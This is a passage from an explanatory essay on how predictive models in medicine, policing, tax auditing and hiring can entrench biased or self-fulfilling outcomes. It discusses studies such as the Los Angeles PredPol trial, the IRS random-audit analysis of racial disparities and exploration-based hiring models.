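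Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment either changes no one's treatment or changes it only where the change doesn't affect the outcome. They call such a model useless for decisions. This is a slight overstatement, because withdrawing an ineffective treatment would still spare patients its side effects.

Retraining can make the harm permanent. In an example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, only to patients whose predicted chance is at least 10%. These patients die without ECMO, so the retrained model puts their chance at 0%. If ECMO later improves, the hospital won't find out whether it could save such patients.

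Balcarcel and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials, in which some hospitals or teams use the model and others don't. Comparing patient outcomes between the two groups shows the effect of using the model, regardless of how its accuracy changes. Such trials can take years, and the model may be out of date by the end. Another option is to predict what would happen under each treatment. In the radiotherapy example, this would show that fast-growing tumours have the worse outlook but benefit more from treatment. These predictions should ideally use data from randomised trials, because otherwise they are reliable only if the data include everything that affected both treatment and outcome.

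### Patients whose recovery nobody can observe

After a cardiac arrest, many patients remain in a coma, and doctors and families have to decide whether to continue life support. If they withdraw it, the patient's death doesn't show whether he or she would otherwise have recovered. This is true even when withdrawing it was the right decision. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* notes that a prediction can prevent doctors from learning even when the outcome would have been the same without it.

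*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 such patients at one US centre. Withdrawal of treatment or another terminal event, such as organ failure, made it impossible to know whether 1,429 of them would have recovered with continued treatment. Labelling all 1,429 as failing to recover would largely train a model to predict when doctors stop treatment. Instead, three to five experts had reviewed each case and estimated the chance of recovery if treatment had continued.

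Shen and colleagues trained models with different amounts of weight on these estimates. Three versions of one model had almost the same AUC among the 1,068 patients with known outcomes:

| Training | AUC, known outcomes | Mean squared error, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
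| Heavy weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it can't show that one model gives far lower chances of recovery than another. That difference could affect treatment, because doctors may consider withdrawing life support when the estimated chance is around 1%. The version closest to the experts also had a squared error of 0.407 on patients with known outcomes, much worse than the 0.25 from predicting a 50% chance for everyone.

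The experts' estimates may also be wrong. If the experts share the pessimism of the doctors who withdrew treatment, a model that matches their estimates will preserve that pessimism. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, while recognising that this leaves less data to learn from. The patients whose outcomes are known may also be a poor guide to the others. Most of those patients in Shen and colleagues' study had recovered. The model trained only on their outcomes gave no weight to the influenced ones, and it predicted much higher chances of recovery for the remaining patients than the experts did.

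### Counting hits but not the innocent people stopped

Even if officers recorded every violation correctly, the number of hits would be a poor measure of success. Manski and Nagin (2017), in *Assessing benefits, costs, and disparate racial impacts of confrontational proactive policing*, set out a fuller objective. Let *ρ* be the share of a group who would commit a crime if police made no proactive stops, and *t* the chance that police stop a member of the group. In their model, stops deter crime, so the crime rate falls to *ρ*(1 − *t*), and stopping a would-be offender always prevents the crime. The social cost per person is:

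*aρ*(1 − *t*)² + *bρ*(1 − *t*)*t* + *c*[1 − *ρ*(1 − *t*)]*t*

The first part is the cost of crimes that succeed, at *a* each. The second is the cost of catching and punishing offenders, at *b* each, and the third is the cost of stopping innocent people, at *c* each. When the best stop rate lies between 0% and 100%, it is:

*t* = [(2*a* − *b*)*ρ* − *c*(1 − *ρ*)] / [2*ρ*(*a* − *b* + *c*)]

The number of hits per person is *ρ*(1 − *t*)*t*, which is highest when *t* is 50%, whatever the costs. If *ρ* = 10%, *a* = 100 and *b* = 20, the two objectives give these results:

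| Cost of stopping one innocent person | Stop rate with the lowest social cost | Stop rate with the most hits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 79% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 50% |

A department that maximises hits ignores the harm to innocent people. It also has no reason to deter crime beyond a certain point, because officers can't find a crime that was deterred. Real deterrence won't follow this simple formula, but more complicated models have the same omission.

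Manski and Nagin report that New York police made nearly 5 million stops between 2002 and 2013, and that 88.1% led to no arrest or summons. One analysis they cite estimated that the 685,000 stops in 2011 reduced crime by 2%. To decide whether the stops were worthwhile, a city needs a value for *c*, and Manski and Nagin knew of no existing estimate. A department can count the innocent people it stops, but that doesn't show how much each stop harms them.

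The model can also justify very different stop rates for different groups. With *c* = 10, police should stop no one in a group with a base crime rate of 5%, but 78% of a group with a rate of 20%. Innocent members of the second group would bear nearly all the burden, even though nobody intended to discriminate. Manski and Nagin would measure this burden by the difference between the groups' stop rates instead of the ratio. In their illustration, based on New York, yearly stops per person fall from 1 in 2011 to 0.03 in 2015 for young Black men, and from 0.1 to 0.003 for young white men. The ratio is 10 in both years, but the difference falls from 0.9 to 0.027.

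### Measures from outside the system

An independent measure can show which explanation of the hit rates is right. If a reliable survey found that 10% of stopped people in both groups carried contraband, the department would know that its officers found only half of the contraband in group A. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* cites two real examples. Researchers in Seattle used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs, and found that police arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than white people who did. Another team measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones, and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after accounting for how much people sped.

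The outside measure must not have the same error as the records. If only half the people in A who carry contraband admit it, a survey will put the group's rate at 5% and seem to confirm the police figures. Phone data avoid this problem for speeding but can't detect most crimes. Anonymous surveys also give only group rates, so a developer can use them to correct an error that affects everyone in a group equally, but not to identify the people the police missed.

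A small sample of true outcomes may be enough to choose between models. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* suggests collecting the true outcome for some people and using it to decide which features to include, even if there are too few cases to train a new model.

### Comparing several outcomes

When no single outcome is trustworthy, an institution can look for disagreement between several. If the hospital in the radiotherapy example tracked survival and treatment as well as the AUC, it would see survival fall in the group that had lost treatment. A before-and-after comparison can still mislead if something else changes at the same time, such as the quality of nursing. Comparing patients' costs with their chronic illnesses can also expose a flawed target.

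Comparing outcomes is most useful when they have different weaknesses. Fogliato and colleagues say that limited evidence suggests unequal enforcement has little effect on arrests for violent crime, and that the evidence of an effect is strongest for drug crime. If a model rates one group as much riskier for drug arrests but not for violent arrests, unequal enforcement is a possible cause. The groups could also differ in which crimes they commit, so the disagreement is a reason to investigate, not proof of bias. Rearrests and reconvictions may agree simply because both depend on whom police arrest.

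A police department could report hits alongside the number of innocent people stopped, which would at least reveal policies that are worse on both counts. According to *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, officers in one set of records frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time, and could have recovered almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks. But when finding more weapons means stopping more innocent people, someone has to decide how much each matters.

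### Correcting a cheap score with audits

Sometimes an accurate measure exists but costs too much to use in every case. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that wants to choose the best of several customer-service systems. A language model scores each conversation for about a cent, and a human review costs about 20 cents. The model's scores may be biased, and more so for some systems than others.

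Ao and colleagues prove that the language model's scores alone can't identify the best system. Suppose the model gives chatbot 1 an average of 0.82 and chatbot 2 an average of 0.70. The scores may be correct, or the model may overrate chatbot 1's long answers by 0.2, in which case chatbot 2 is better. Both situations produce the same scores, however many conversations the company collects, so any method that uses only the scores will choose the wrong chatbot at least half the time in one of them. This is the same identification problem as with the hit rates.

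Human reviews supply the missing information, but the company can still misuse them. Suppose the language model gives chatbot 1 a score of 0.9 on 80 conversations and 0.5 on 20. Reviewers would agree with all the high scores but give 0.2 to each of the other 20, so the true average is 0.76. The company reviews all 20 low-scoring conversations and a random 8 of the 80 high-scoring ones. In these 28 conversations, the reviewers' scores are on average 0.21 lower than the model's. If the company subtracted 0.21 from the model's score for every conversation, it would estimate chatbot 1's quality at 0.61 and wrongly prefer chatbot 2, whose true average is 0.70.

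Ao and colleagues prove that this kind of error can persist even with unlimited reviews, because the company has mostly checked the conversations where the language model does badly. Their remedy is inverse-probability weighting. With *F* for the cheap score, *Y* for the reviewer's score and *π* for the chance of a review, the estimate is:

average of *F* over all cases + (1/*n*) × sum of (*Y* − *F*)/*π* over reviewed cases

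Here *n* is the total number of cases, reviewed or not. Each of the 8 high-scoring conversations had a 10% chance of review, so it counts ten times, while each low-scoring one counts once. The errors add up to 20 × (−0.3) = −6, which is −0.06 per conversation. The corrected estimate is 0.82 − 0.06 = 0.76, the true average.

The company can still concentrate a fixed number of reviews where they are most useful. Ao and colleagues show that the chance of a review should be proportional to the typical size of the language model's error. If the error is usually about 0.3 for complaints and 0.1 for simple questions, the company should review complaints three times as often as simple questions. In a test on sorting customer-support requests, their method chose the best system in all 40 trials and cut the cost of human reviews by 90%.

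As with patrols, every kind of case must have some known chance of review, and the reviewers must be unbiased on average. A police department could meet these conditions by having a second team repeat some searches. Suppose officers search 1,000 people in group A and find nothing on 950. The second team searches a random 95 of the 950 and finds contraband on 5. Because the team repeated one in ten of these searches, each find counts ten times. The officers therefore missed about 50 carriers, and the true rate is about 10%, twice the recorded rate. If the second team overlooks the same hiding places, the corrected figure will still be too low.

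A second search can find contraband that the first one missed because the contraband is still there. But once doctors withdraw life support, no reviewer can observe whether the patient would have recovered with it, so the experts consulted after cardiac arrests could only give opinions.

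## Simulations and a field trial of predictive policing

Police departments can't count the crimes they miss, but in a simulation researchers set the amount of crime themselves, so they can measure the errors in a model's predictions. Much of this work concerns PredPol, a commercial program founded in 2012. According to a column from the American Mathematical Society, it grew out of research by a team that included the anthropologist P. Jeffrey Brantingham and the mathematician Andrea Bertozzi. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) reports that almost sixty US cities were using it by 2015. Simulations suggested that its algorithm could be seriously biased, but a randomised trial in Los Angeles found no sign that it changed the ethnic mix of arrests.

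As Jabri explains, PredPol divided a city into boxes measuring 500 by 500 feet and told officers which ones to patrol on each shift. It used only the type, place and time of recorded crimes. The algorithm borrows from models of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while:

predicted crimes per day in a box = *μ* + the sum of *θωe*<sup>−*ωt*</sup> over the crimes on file there

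Here *μ* is the box's long-run rate, *t* is the number of days since each crime, *θ* is the average number of further crimes each one sets off, and *ω* determines how quickly the effect fades. If *θ* is 0.3 and the effect halves every week, so that *ω* is about 0.1, a recorded burglary raises the predicted rate by 0.03 crimes a day at first and by 0.015 a week later, while an unrecorded burglary doesn't change the prediction.

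### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran the published algorithm on the Oakland Police Department's drug-crime records. To estimate where people actually used drugs, they combined a 2011 national survey on drug use with a synthetic population, a set of imaginary residents with the same demographic make-up as the city. By these estimates, drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland. In the police records, however, drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as in the rest of the city.

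Lum and Isaac then had the algorithm choose where to patrol on each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about equal in all three groups. The algorithm reproduced the pattern already in the records. Feedback had not yet played a part, because the simulated patrols added no new crimes to those records.

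To add feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would record 20% more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them, and used those extra crimes in later predictions. Predicted crime became increasingly concentrated in the places the algorithm was already targeting. This loop is weaker than the one in the urn model because the data still included every crime originally recorded in places without patrols. But its strength depends on the 20% figure, which they chose for illustration.

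The estimates of drug use are also rough. A national survey can miss local differences, and some people lie about using drugs, though Lum and Isaac argue that people have far more reason to hide drug use from the police than from a survey. Survey errors alone are unlikely to explain a 200-fold gap. But drug dealing could be more concentrated than drug use, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference in the offences police were pursuing.

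### Filtering what PredPol learns

Ensign and colleagues used the same Oakland data to test their repair, which discards some of the crimes that patrols find before the program can learn from them. They compared the area with the most drug incidents on file with the second-highest area, and then with one chosen at random:

| Area | Drug incidents on file | Estimated incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
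| Most incidents | 609 | 3.69 |
| Second most | 379 | 2.82 |
| Chosen at random | 7 | 2.36 |

If patrols were proportional to estimated crime, the top area would get 56.7% of them in the first comparison and 61.0% in the second. Based on the records alone, it would get 62% and 99%.

On each simulated day, PredPol trained on the previous 180 days of incidents and predicted a crime rate for both areas. The department then chose one area at random, with probability proportional to its predicted rate, and officers there found crimes at the estimated true rate. Ensign and colleagues repeated each one-year simulation 300 times.

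Without the repair, the top area's share of patrols varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct figure. The 180-day window couldn't solve this, because by the time it had removed the old, lopsided records, the program was learning entirely from patrols it had directed itself. With the repair, the share fluctuated around 56.7% and 61.0%. Adding crimes reported by residents did not make the ordinary program reliable, but the program worked when Ensign and colleagues also filtered the crimes that patrols found.

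Even the repaired predictions were noisy. This may be partly because, at a 61% share, the filter discards more than half of what patrols find. The simulation also assumed, as the urn model does, that officers notice crime equally well everywhere.

### Victims' reports in Bogotá

Developers of predictive policing objected that the Oakland simulation used the wrong kind of data. PredPol said its system did not use arrests or drug offences, and the makers of HunchLab, a rival program, said theirs relied on reports from victims. HRDAG, the research group behind the Oakland study, replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland records also included drug incidents that led to no arrest.

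Using victims' reports weakens the feedback loop, as in the urn model. But *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), which describes a field experiment in Pittsburgh, warns that loops remain possible with victimless offences such as drug crimes, where police have more discretion.

But a model can be biased even without a feedback loop. Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries a month, and victims report 28 in the first and 13 in the second. A model trained on these reports will predict more than twice as much burglary in the first district. If police allocate patrols in proportion to the predictions, that district will get 68% of them instead of half. Retraining the model will leave the error about the same, because victims will report roughly the same numbers next month.

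Those reporting rates come from Kennedy and Usaquén, two districts of Bogotá. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) took them from a 2014 survey of about 10,000 residents, which asked whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. Reporting rates across the city's 19 urban districts ranged from 13% to 33%. Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime to match the survey, removed the crimes that victims would not have reported, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day, the model picked the 50 one-kilometre squares where it predicted the most crime.

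When trained on every crime, the model picked about the right number of squares in each district. When trained only on reported crimes, it picked 20% of the correct number in Usaquén and 126% in Kennedy. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, where victims reported 15% of crimes, a square needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before the model would pick it. A much simpler model, based on a moving average of crime counts, had similar biases.

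A department could try dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate. Akpinar and colleagues tested this with the simulation's exact rates. In many districts, the number of squares selected came close to the correct figure, but they were often the wrong squares. For example, suppose victims in one district report 20% of crimes, and one square there has 15 crimes while another has 10. By chance, the police may receive two reports from the first square and three from the second. Dividing by 20% gives estimates of 10 and 15, which add up to the right total but put the squares in the wrong order. Real surveys would be harder to use because they usually record where victims live, not where the crimes took place.

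The study did not simulate patrols, so it can't show how policing affects reporting. Akpinar and colleagues cite research from Milwaukee, where residents of Black neighbourhoods became far less likely to report crime after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. If harsh policing discourages victims from calling the police, a model trained on victims' reports will underestimate crime in their neighbourhoods.

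### The Los Angeles trial

Between November 2011 and January 2013, police in three Los Angeles divisions took part in a randomised trial of PredPol's method. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. The algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days and a crime analyst picked them on the others, but the officers did not know which. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

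*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on the two kinds of day. A news investigation republished by the AI Incident Database attributes this analysis to PredPol's founders. The table shows each group's share of the arrests, with the North Hollywood count adjusted because the algorithm was used on fewer days there.

| Division | Who chose the boxes | Arrests | Black | Latino | White |
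|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | Analyst | 1,016 | 12% | 69% | 20% |
| Foothill | Algorithm | 1,092 | 11% | 69% | 20% |
| North Hollywood | Analyst | 1,614 | 15% | 57% | 28% |
| North Hollywood | Algorithm | 1,531 | 15% | 57% | 28% |
| Southwest | Analyst | 2,840 | 66% | 30% | 4% |
| Southwest | Algorithm | 2,702 | 67% | 30% | 3% |

The shares are almost identical, and chance could easily explain the small differences. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled, from 169 on analyst days to 326 on algorithm days, but reported crime more than doubled too. Police made about 10 arrests per 100 reported crimes in the analysts' boxes and 9 in the algorithm's. Brantingham and colleagues therefore suggest that arrests rose because the algorithm better predicted where crime would occur.

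The evidence on ethnicity is weaker than the first table suggests. Only 3% of arrests on analyst days and 6% on algorithm days took place inside the boxes, so a change in whom officers arrested there would barely have affected division totals. Arrests inside the boxes were also too few to give a precise estimate. In Southwest, Black people accounted for 71 of 102 of these arrests on analyst days and 158 of 208 on algorithm days, a rise from 70% to 76%. A simple 95% confidence interval for this change runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17. The trial makes a drastic shift unlikely, but a moderate one could have occurred.

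### Why the trial and the simulations can both be right

The Oakland simulation compared patrols with an estimate of actual drug use, whereas the Los Angeles trial compared an algorithm's patrols with an analyst's. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal crime, but one accounts for 70% of the recorded crime. If the algorithm and the analyst both rely on the records, each will send about 70% of patrols there. Arrests will look the same on the algorithm's days as on the analyst's, even though patrols should have been split equally.

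Brantingham and colleagues accept that their results can't show whether Los Angeles police arrested Black and Latino people out of proportion to their offending. To find out, they would have needed to know how many offences police missed in each group. The study also had no figures for stops and searches that did not end in arrest.

The trial's design would also have hidden a feedback loop. Because the type of map could change from one day to the next, the analysts and the algorithm could both use what police had recorded on algorithm days when making later maps. A better test for feedback would use the algorithm in some areas and analysts in others, keep their records separate, and run long enough for the records to diverge. The Los Angeles trial lasted between five and eight months in each division.

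The trial used reports of burglaries and thefts, which depend less on patrols than drug records do. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a department bases its predictions on arrests or on offences that police have discretion to pursue.

Jabri compared boxes that PredPol sent to officers with similar boxes that it did not send, which was not possible in the trial. In November 2019, police in a US jurisdiction of over a million people added burglaries to the crimes used to generate their PredPol maps. This changed which boxes officers saw, but PredPol kept calculating boxes the old way in the background. Jabri found that sending boxes to officers prevented about 3 serious crimes per 1,000 boxes but widened racial disparities in arrests. Arrests of white people for serious violent crimes fell, and there was weaker evidence that arrests of Black people in traffic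 incidents rose.

These results suggest that patrolling an area can lead a model to send either fewer or more patrols there later. Because patrols prevent serious crimes, fewer are recorded, and a model trained on those records would send fewer patrols next time. If officers also record more traffic offences where they patrol, a model trained on those offences would send more.

### Newer simulations and an experiment with police captains

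Four studies from 2025 and 2026 refine this picture but don't overturn it, and none followed real patrols. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with hot-spot mapping, an older method that sends police wherever past crimes cluster. The study replayed 300 days of recorded crime in Baltimore under eight combinations of police numbers, crime types and reporting. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, so two officers would detect 75% of crimes and three 87.5%.

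On average, PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight scenarios. In five, it also had the smallest gap between the average police shares of Black and white neighbourhoods. But its distribution of police among neighbourhoods grew more unequal over time in all eight, while that of hot-spot mapping with a year of data did so in only three. An algorithm can therefore look better than existing practice in a short comparison and still have a feedback problem. The bias also varied in direction, with PredPol's patrols shifting towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but mostly towards white ones when it used all recorded crimes.

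Semsar and colleagues treated Baltimore's recorded crimes as all the crimes that occurred and, in the scenarios with reporting, gave every neighbourhood the same 40% reporting rate. Their simulation therefore leaves out the unequal reporting that distorted predictions in the Bogotá study.

Other researchers have tried to separate reporting from crime. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026) simulates crime in Bolivia and counts true victims separately from police reports, so a reform that makes people trust the police can increase reports without increasing crime. A patrol model trained on those reports would wrongly predict more crime. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes flagging areas whose recorded crimes differ from those of otherwise similar areas. This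 could help a department decide where to conduct surveys, but it doesn't estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

People may not use reporting rates even when they know them. *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2026, preliminary draft) tested 182 captains in Colombia's national police. The captains saw the number of reports and the reporting rate for two imaginary neighbourhoods and had to say which had more crime. For example, 120 reports at a 75% reporting rate imply 160 crimes, but 100 reports at a 50% rate imply 200. The captains were right 77% of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, but only 41% when it did not.

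In some rounds, predicting more crime in a city raised its reporting rate in the next round, much as patrols can make crime more visible. An earlier draft, *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (2025), reports that when one city also had higher reporting rates from the start, 37% of the captains fell into a self-reinforcing pattern of overestimating its crime.

González and colleagues also gave some captains advice from an algorithm that corrected for reporting rates. The advice did not improve their predictions on average. Captains who already corrected for reporting rates tended to follow it, while those who ignored reporting rates often overrode it when it contradicted the raw number of reports.

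## Random audits and natural experiments

Unlike a police department, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a fairly good record of the errors it would otherwise miss, because it audits some tax returns at random. Between 2010 and 2014, it randomly selected roughly 13,500 to 15,500 returns a year, regardless of what its models predicted, and checked them almost line by line. Researchers have used these audits to work out whom the IRS would audit if its model had a different target. This is the closest anyone has come to testing with real data whether outcomes can expose a biased objective and point to a better one.

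### Two gaps in ordinary audit records

For tax year 2014, the IRS audited about 0.5% of returns because a rule, a model or an examiner had flagged them. These ordinary audits reveal nothing about returns the agency did not audit, which is the selective labels problem. Many also check only one item, such as whether a child really lives with the taxpayer, so they would not uncover income the same person had hidden. An agency that learned only from such audits could become very good at finding one kind of error without discovering that another kind cost more.

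A random audit fills both gaps because it covers the whole return and anyone can be chosen. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) combined 71,878 random audits with records of about 148 million returns and 780,000 ordinary audits. Some kinds of return were more likely to be drawn, so the researchers weighted the random audits to represent all taxpayers, as in inverse-probability weighting. They also had to assume that these audits found the true figures. Auditors miss some hidden income, but mainly among the highest earners, who have little effect on the main findings.

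### Estimating race from names and addresses

Tax returns don't record race, so Elzayn and colleagues used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they were Black. They then made two estimates of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers, one likely to be too low and the other likely to be too high.

Suppose 1,000 taxpayers each have an 80% chance of being Black and another 1,000 each have a 20% chance. The IRS audits 36 people in the first set and 14 in the second.

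- **Sharing out the audits:** The first method counts 80% of the 36 audits and 20% of the 14 as audits of Black taxpayers. This gives audit rates of 3.2% for Black taxpayers and 1.8% for everyone else, a gap of about 1.3 percentage points. The estimate is too low if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other people with the same estimated probability.
- **Extending the trend:** The audit rate rises from 1.4% to 3.6% as the probability rises from 20% to 80%. The second method extends this line to 0% and 100%, which gives a gap of about 3.7 points. The estimate is too high if, within each race, people with a higher estimated probability face more audits for some other reason, such as lower income.

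If both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates. Elzayn and colleagues checked the conditions on about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to voter records in North Carolina, where most voters had stated their race. Both conditions held for taxpayers as a whole.

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. Deliberate discrimination is an unlikely cause because the agency does not know taxpayers' race and selects most of the relevant returns automatically.

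### Which errors the model looked for

Most of the racial gap in audit rates arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for workers on low and middle incomes. By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 3.0% of Black claimants and 1.0% of other claimants. The gap remained among people who had underreported their tax by similar amounts, so larger errors by Black claimants could not fully explain it.

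The details of the selection process are secret, but according to public documents, the main program for EITC returns looks for people who wrongly claim refundable credits. These credits, which include the EITC, can produce a payment even if the person owes no tax. The program does not directly target claimants who underpay by hiding income.

Elzayn and colleagues tested whether the choice of target mattered. They treated the randomly audited EITC returns as the whole population of claimants, ranked them by different targets and selected the top 1.45%, the same share that the IRS audited. Some rankings used the true amounts that the random audits had found, while others used the predictions of a model with roughly the same information as the IRS.

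| How returns are ranked | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreporting per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Predicted credit errors | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True credit errors | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

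When the target was total underreporting, the racial gap reversed and the average audit found more unpaid tax. The model that predicted credit errors produced nearly the same gap as the IRS. This is good but indirect evidence that the agency's target contributed to the disparity.

The two targets select different mistakes. Of the returns with the largest credit errors, 80% wrongly claimed a child or other dependent. Of those with the most total underreporting, 86% hid business income, often so much that a well-paid person appeared poor enough for the EITC. Mistakes about dependents were more common among Black claimants (27% of returns, compared with 16%), perhaps because the rules often prevent people from claiming an unmarried partner's child and Black Americans are less likely to be married. The claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black.

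### Likelihood or dollars

A model can predict either how likely a tax return is to contain an error or how many dollars the error is expected to involve. Suppose a parent has a 90% chance of having wrongly claimed $3,000, and a shop owner has a 40% chance of having hidden $20,000 in tax. A model that predicts likelihood would select the parent for audit, but one that predicts dollars would select the shop owner, whose expected amount is $8,000 compared with the parent's $2,700.

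The first version of the study, from January 2023, emphasised this difference. According to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023), a model that predicted the likelihood of underreporting by at least $100 would select Black taxpayers for audit more often than others, as the IRS did, while a model that predicted the amount underreported would select them less often.

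The 2024 version qualifies this conclusion. Switching the model from the dollar amount of underreporting to its likelihood raised the audit rate of Black claimants relative to others when the model counted every kind of underreporting, but reduced the gap when it counted only credit errors. The IRS focused on credit errors, so a preference for likelihood over dollars does not explain the disparity, and the choice of which errors to count mattered more.

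### Bad predictions as well as a questionable target

If the IRS had known the true size of every credit error, the gap would have been about 1.1 percentage points instead of nearly 2. This suggests that, besides the problem with the target, the predictions were less accurate for Black claimants in a way that led to more audits.

Missing records may be one reason for the gap. The IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a claimant is related to a child. Elzayn and colleagues found that information about the father was missing for 54% of Black claimants and 37% of other claimants, so the agency may be more likely to doubt valid claims from Black fathers. When the researchers removed six features strongly related to race from their own model of credit errors, the gap shrank and the model still found about as many errors.

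Better predictions could therefore reduce the disparity even if the IRS kept its target, but perfect predictions of credit errors would still leave a 1.1-point gap.

### Why the new target is harder to use

Auditing a business costs more than checking a claim about a child. The IRS spent an average of $370 auditing an EITC return with substantial business income and $23 auditing any other EITC return. If it selected the same number of EITC returns by predicted total underreporting instead of predicted credit errors, the share of audited returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, and the cost of the audits would rise almost tenfold. Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the extra unpaid tax found would far exceed the extra cost.

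That estimate may be too optimistic. In *How the Tax World Has Responded to Stanford's Study*, Shaw reports that Tom Hertz of the IRS, a co-author of the study, pointed out that the revenue figures hold only if every audit is as thorough as a random one, which takes about 18 hours. Most EITC audits take about an hour and a half. A short exchange of letters may fail to find hidden business income even when the model has picked the right person. Hertz's objection is mainly to the revenue estimate, and he agreed that targeting revenue would lead to fewer audits of Black claimants.

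### What the IRS did next

Hertz and three other IRS officials repeated the main analysis and found that the racial gap was fairly stable over time. In May 2023, IRS Commissioner Danny Werfel told the Senate that the agency's initial findings also supported the study's conclusion. He wrote that the agency was evaluating changes to its selection methods, including a focus on broader tax issues instead of EITC errors. Senator Ron Wyden said Werfel had committed to fixing the problem before the next filing season.

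In a second letter in September 2023, Werfel announced that the IRS would substantially reduce the number of mail audits focused on refundable credits. Such a cut can narrow the gap in audit rates without changing the model's target. The agency also planned to study whether it could check more business deductions by mail, which would make the broader target cheaper to use.

There was also pressure in the other direction. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*, the share of EITC payments that were improper rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2022. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order on racial equity that had prompted the original study.

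Elzayn and colleagues only calculated the new target's effects on old returns. Their estimates of the racial gap end with tax year 2018, so they can't show whether the IRS's later changes reduced it. The random audits revealed the disparity's likely cause and a better target for raising revenue, but correcting the system also required money, staff and a decision by the IRS.

### A hiring model that seeks out unfamiliar applicants

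Companies rarely interview applicants at random, so they have no equivalent of the IRS's random audits. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) studied a large US company that received 88,666 applications for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science between 2016 and early 2019. Its recruiters rejected 95% of applicants after reading their applications, and the company hired about 10% of the people they interviewed.

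Li and colleagues built two models to choose which job applicants to interview. Both predicted whether an applicant would receive and accept an offer if interviewed. The models started with the results of interviews from 2016 and 2017, then evaluated applicants from 2018 and 2019 in batches of 100, updating as new results came in.

The first model simply chose the applicants with the best predictions. The second added an exploration bonus for applicants who were unlike those in its training data:

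score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 15% and little uncertainty, so the bonus is 2 points and the score is 17. Another has a predicted chance of 12% but an unusual background, so the bonus is 8 points and the score is 20. The second model would interview the second applicant. As the model gets data on more people with that background, the bonus shrinks. For a rare yes-or-no feature considered alone, quadrupling the number of examples roughly halves the bonus.

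| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic applicants among those chosen | Women among those chosen | Estimated share of interviews that lead to a hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Model without a bonus | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Model with a bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Both models seemed to choose much better than the recruiters. Black and Hispanic applicants' share of those selected fell by more than half under the model without an exploration bonus and more than doubled under the model with one. The bonus lowered the estimated hiring yield by 5 percentage points over these 16 months, though in theory what the model learns should make up for such losses over a longer period.

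The bonus did not require the company to set a racial target. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the models' data, the exploring model still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did. But this increase could fade as the bonuses shrink, if the model learns that the applicants it chose are less likely to be hired.

### How interviews that never happened were estimated

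Li and colleagues knew the race and gender of everyone the models chose, but had hiring results only for people the recruiters had interviewed. They used three methods to deal with the missing results.

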